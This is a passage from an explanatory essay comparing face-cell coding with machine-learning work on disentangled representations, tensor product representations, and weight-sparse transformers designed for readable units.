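where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four components with equal variance give 4, while one component with variance 1 and three with variance 0.1 give about 1.6. Networks with higher values predicted the recordings better, and other groups found the same relation for monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation isn't strong evidence yet, but it gives another reason not to infer matching units from a good regression score.

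For face cells, the lesson is that a shared task doesn't guarantee shared units unless the network's targets and constraints favour them too.

### What separate factors buy

Researchers have also tried to build networks with disentangled units, another kind of coordinate code, in which each factor has a separate unit. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) traces the idea to work by Yoshua Bengio in 2009. Researchers hoped that such networks would learn new tasks from fewer examples, but Locatello and colleagues found no such benefit. Researchers also hoped that the networks would handle new combinations of familiar factors, much as a person who has never seen a pink elephant can imagine one.

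*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits after removing some combinations of digit and style, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s. The network could still reconstruct digits with the missing combinations, and its units encoded their features correctly. This early result was encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because thickening a 7 changes its strokes in much the same way as thickening a 1.

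Montero and colleagues tested the idea in *The role of disentanglement in generalisation* (2021) and returned to it in *Lost in latent space* (2022), which examines how disentangled models fail at new combinations. A 2024 paper by the same group, as summarised in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), found that a highly disentangled model can still fail on new combinations when the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

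Suppose a network has separate units that perfectly encode two factors, x and y, and has to predict the brightness of one pixel. Its training includes the combinations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not (1, 1). If the brightness is x + y, a network that has learned to add the factors will correctly predict 2 for the missing combination. If the brightness is x·y, it is 0 in all three training examples, so a network that always predicts 0 fits them perfectly but is wrong for (1, 1), where the brightness is 1. The units represent the new combination correctly in both cases, but in the second the network hasn't learned how the factors combine, and having separate units for them doesn't provide that information.

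Measuring how much disentanglement helps is also hard. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* reports that the usual scores can pair units with the wrong factors and miss information spread over many units. The second flaw could be serious in a network like Parde and colleagues', which spread information about gender over many units.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* uses a different design for interacting factors. It builds on tensor product representations, which store each value together with its role. A yellow triangle becomes

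O = f(yellow)·r(colour)ᵀ + f(triangle)·r(shape)ᵀ

where each f is a list of numbers for a value, each r is a list for a role, and each product is a table of numbers. If the role lists have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying O by r(shape) cancels the colour term and leaves f(triangle). The network can therefore look up the yellow object and then ask for its shape. The roles can be any perpendicular directions, so this design gives the population of units an explicit set of coordinates without requiring any single unit to be readable.

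### Building networks with readable units

Some networks are designed specifically to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models whose training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others.

This restriction makes it matter whether a quantity is aligned with a single unit's axis. If one unit encodes width, a unit in the next layer can read width through a single connection. If a rotation spreads width over two units, the next-layer unit needs two connections, and with 1,000 units and an arbitrary rotation it could need all 1,000. When connections are scarce, training should therefore favor giving separate units to the quantities that later units need, though these may not be quantities a person would choose.

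The OpenAI researchers measured readability by looking for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do each of several simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit severely impaired performance on its task, even when the rest of the network was intact. This result is better evidence than a list of texts that activate a unit, because it shows that the model uses the circuit's units.

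A smaller circuit is easier to study, but its units may be switches or detectors instead of coordinates. The circuit tests show that a unit matters to a task, but they don't show that its activation rises steadily along an axis or stays flat at right angles to it. The comparison also matches models that predict text about equally well, so it doesn't measure how many more units or how much more training a sparse model may need to reach that level.

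*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It tested a sparse model trained on computer code, a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted one at a time, far more than in the ordinary models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, so only the result for the non-zero weights matters. It claims only that the sparse models keep "some language modeling capability", and Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards.

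Another option is to limit how many units are active at once, as *Sparse Transformer* did. Each unit then responds to fewer texts, which can make it easier to explain. But the limit may also favour detectors, which are usually silent, over axis units, which respond to some degree to nearly everything.

Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary ones. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. The bridges are linear maps, so they can connect a readable unit in the sparse model to a direction spread over many units in the ordinary one. A successful bridge would therefore be evidence that information can be decoded linearly from the ordinary model, but not that the ordinary model's individual units are readable.

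### Have face cells inspired any algorithms?

Tsao also suggested in 2017 that the face-cell code could inspire new face-recognition algorithms, but none of the designs above came from that code. The grid networks were inspired by grid cells, disentangled networks developed from a 2009 idea, and weight-sparse transformers were designed to avoid the tangled circuits of ordinary language models. The β-VAE is the design most closely linked to face cells, because Higgins and colleagues compared its units with them, but they did so after the method existed.

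The face-recognition networks that Dong and colleagues tested aren't an example either. The earliest of them appeared in 2014, three years before the face-cell paper, and they are trained to tell people apart, not to measure faces along the axes of a face space. The closest thing to an algorithm based on the code is Dong and colleagues' set of linear classifiers, but those used the coordinates of a face space, which neuroscience had borrowed from computer vision.
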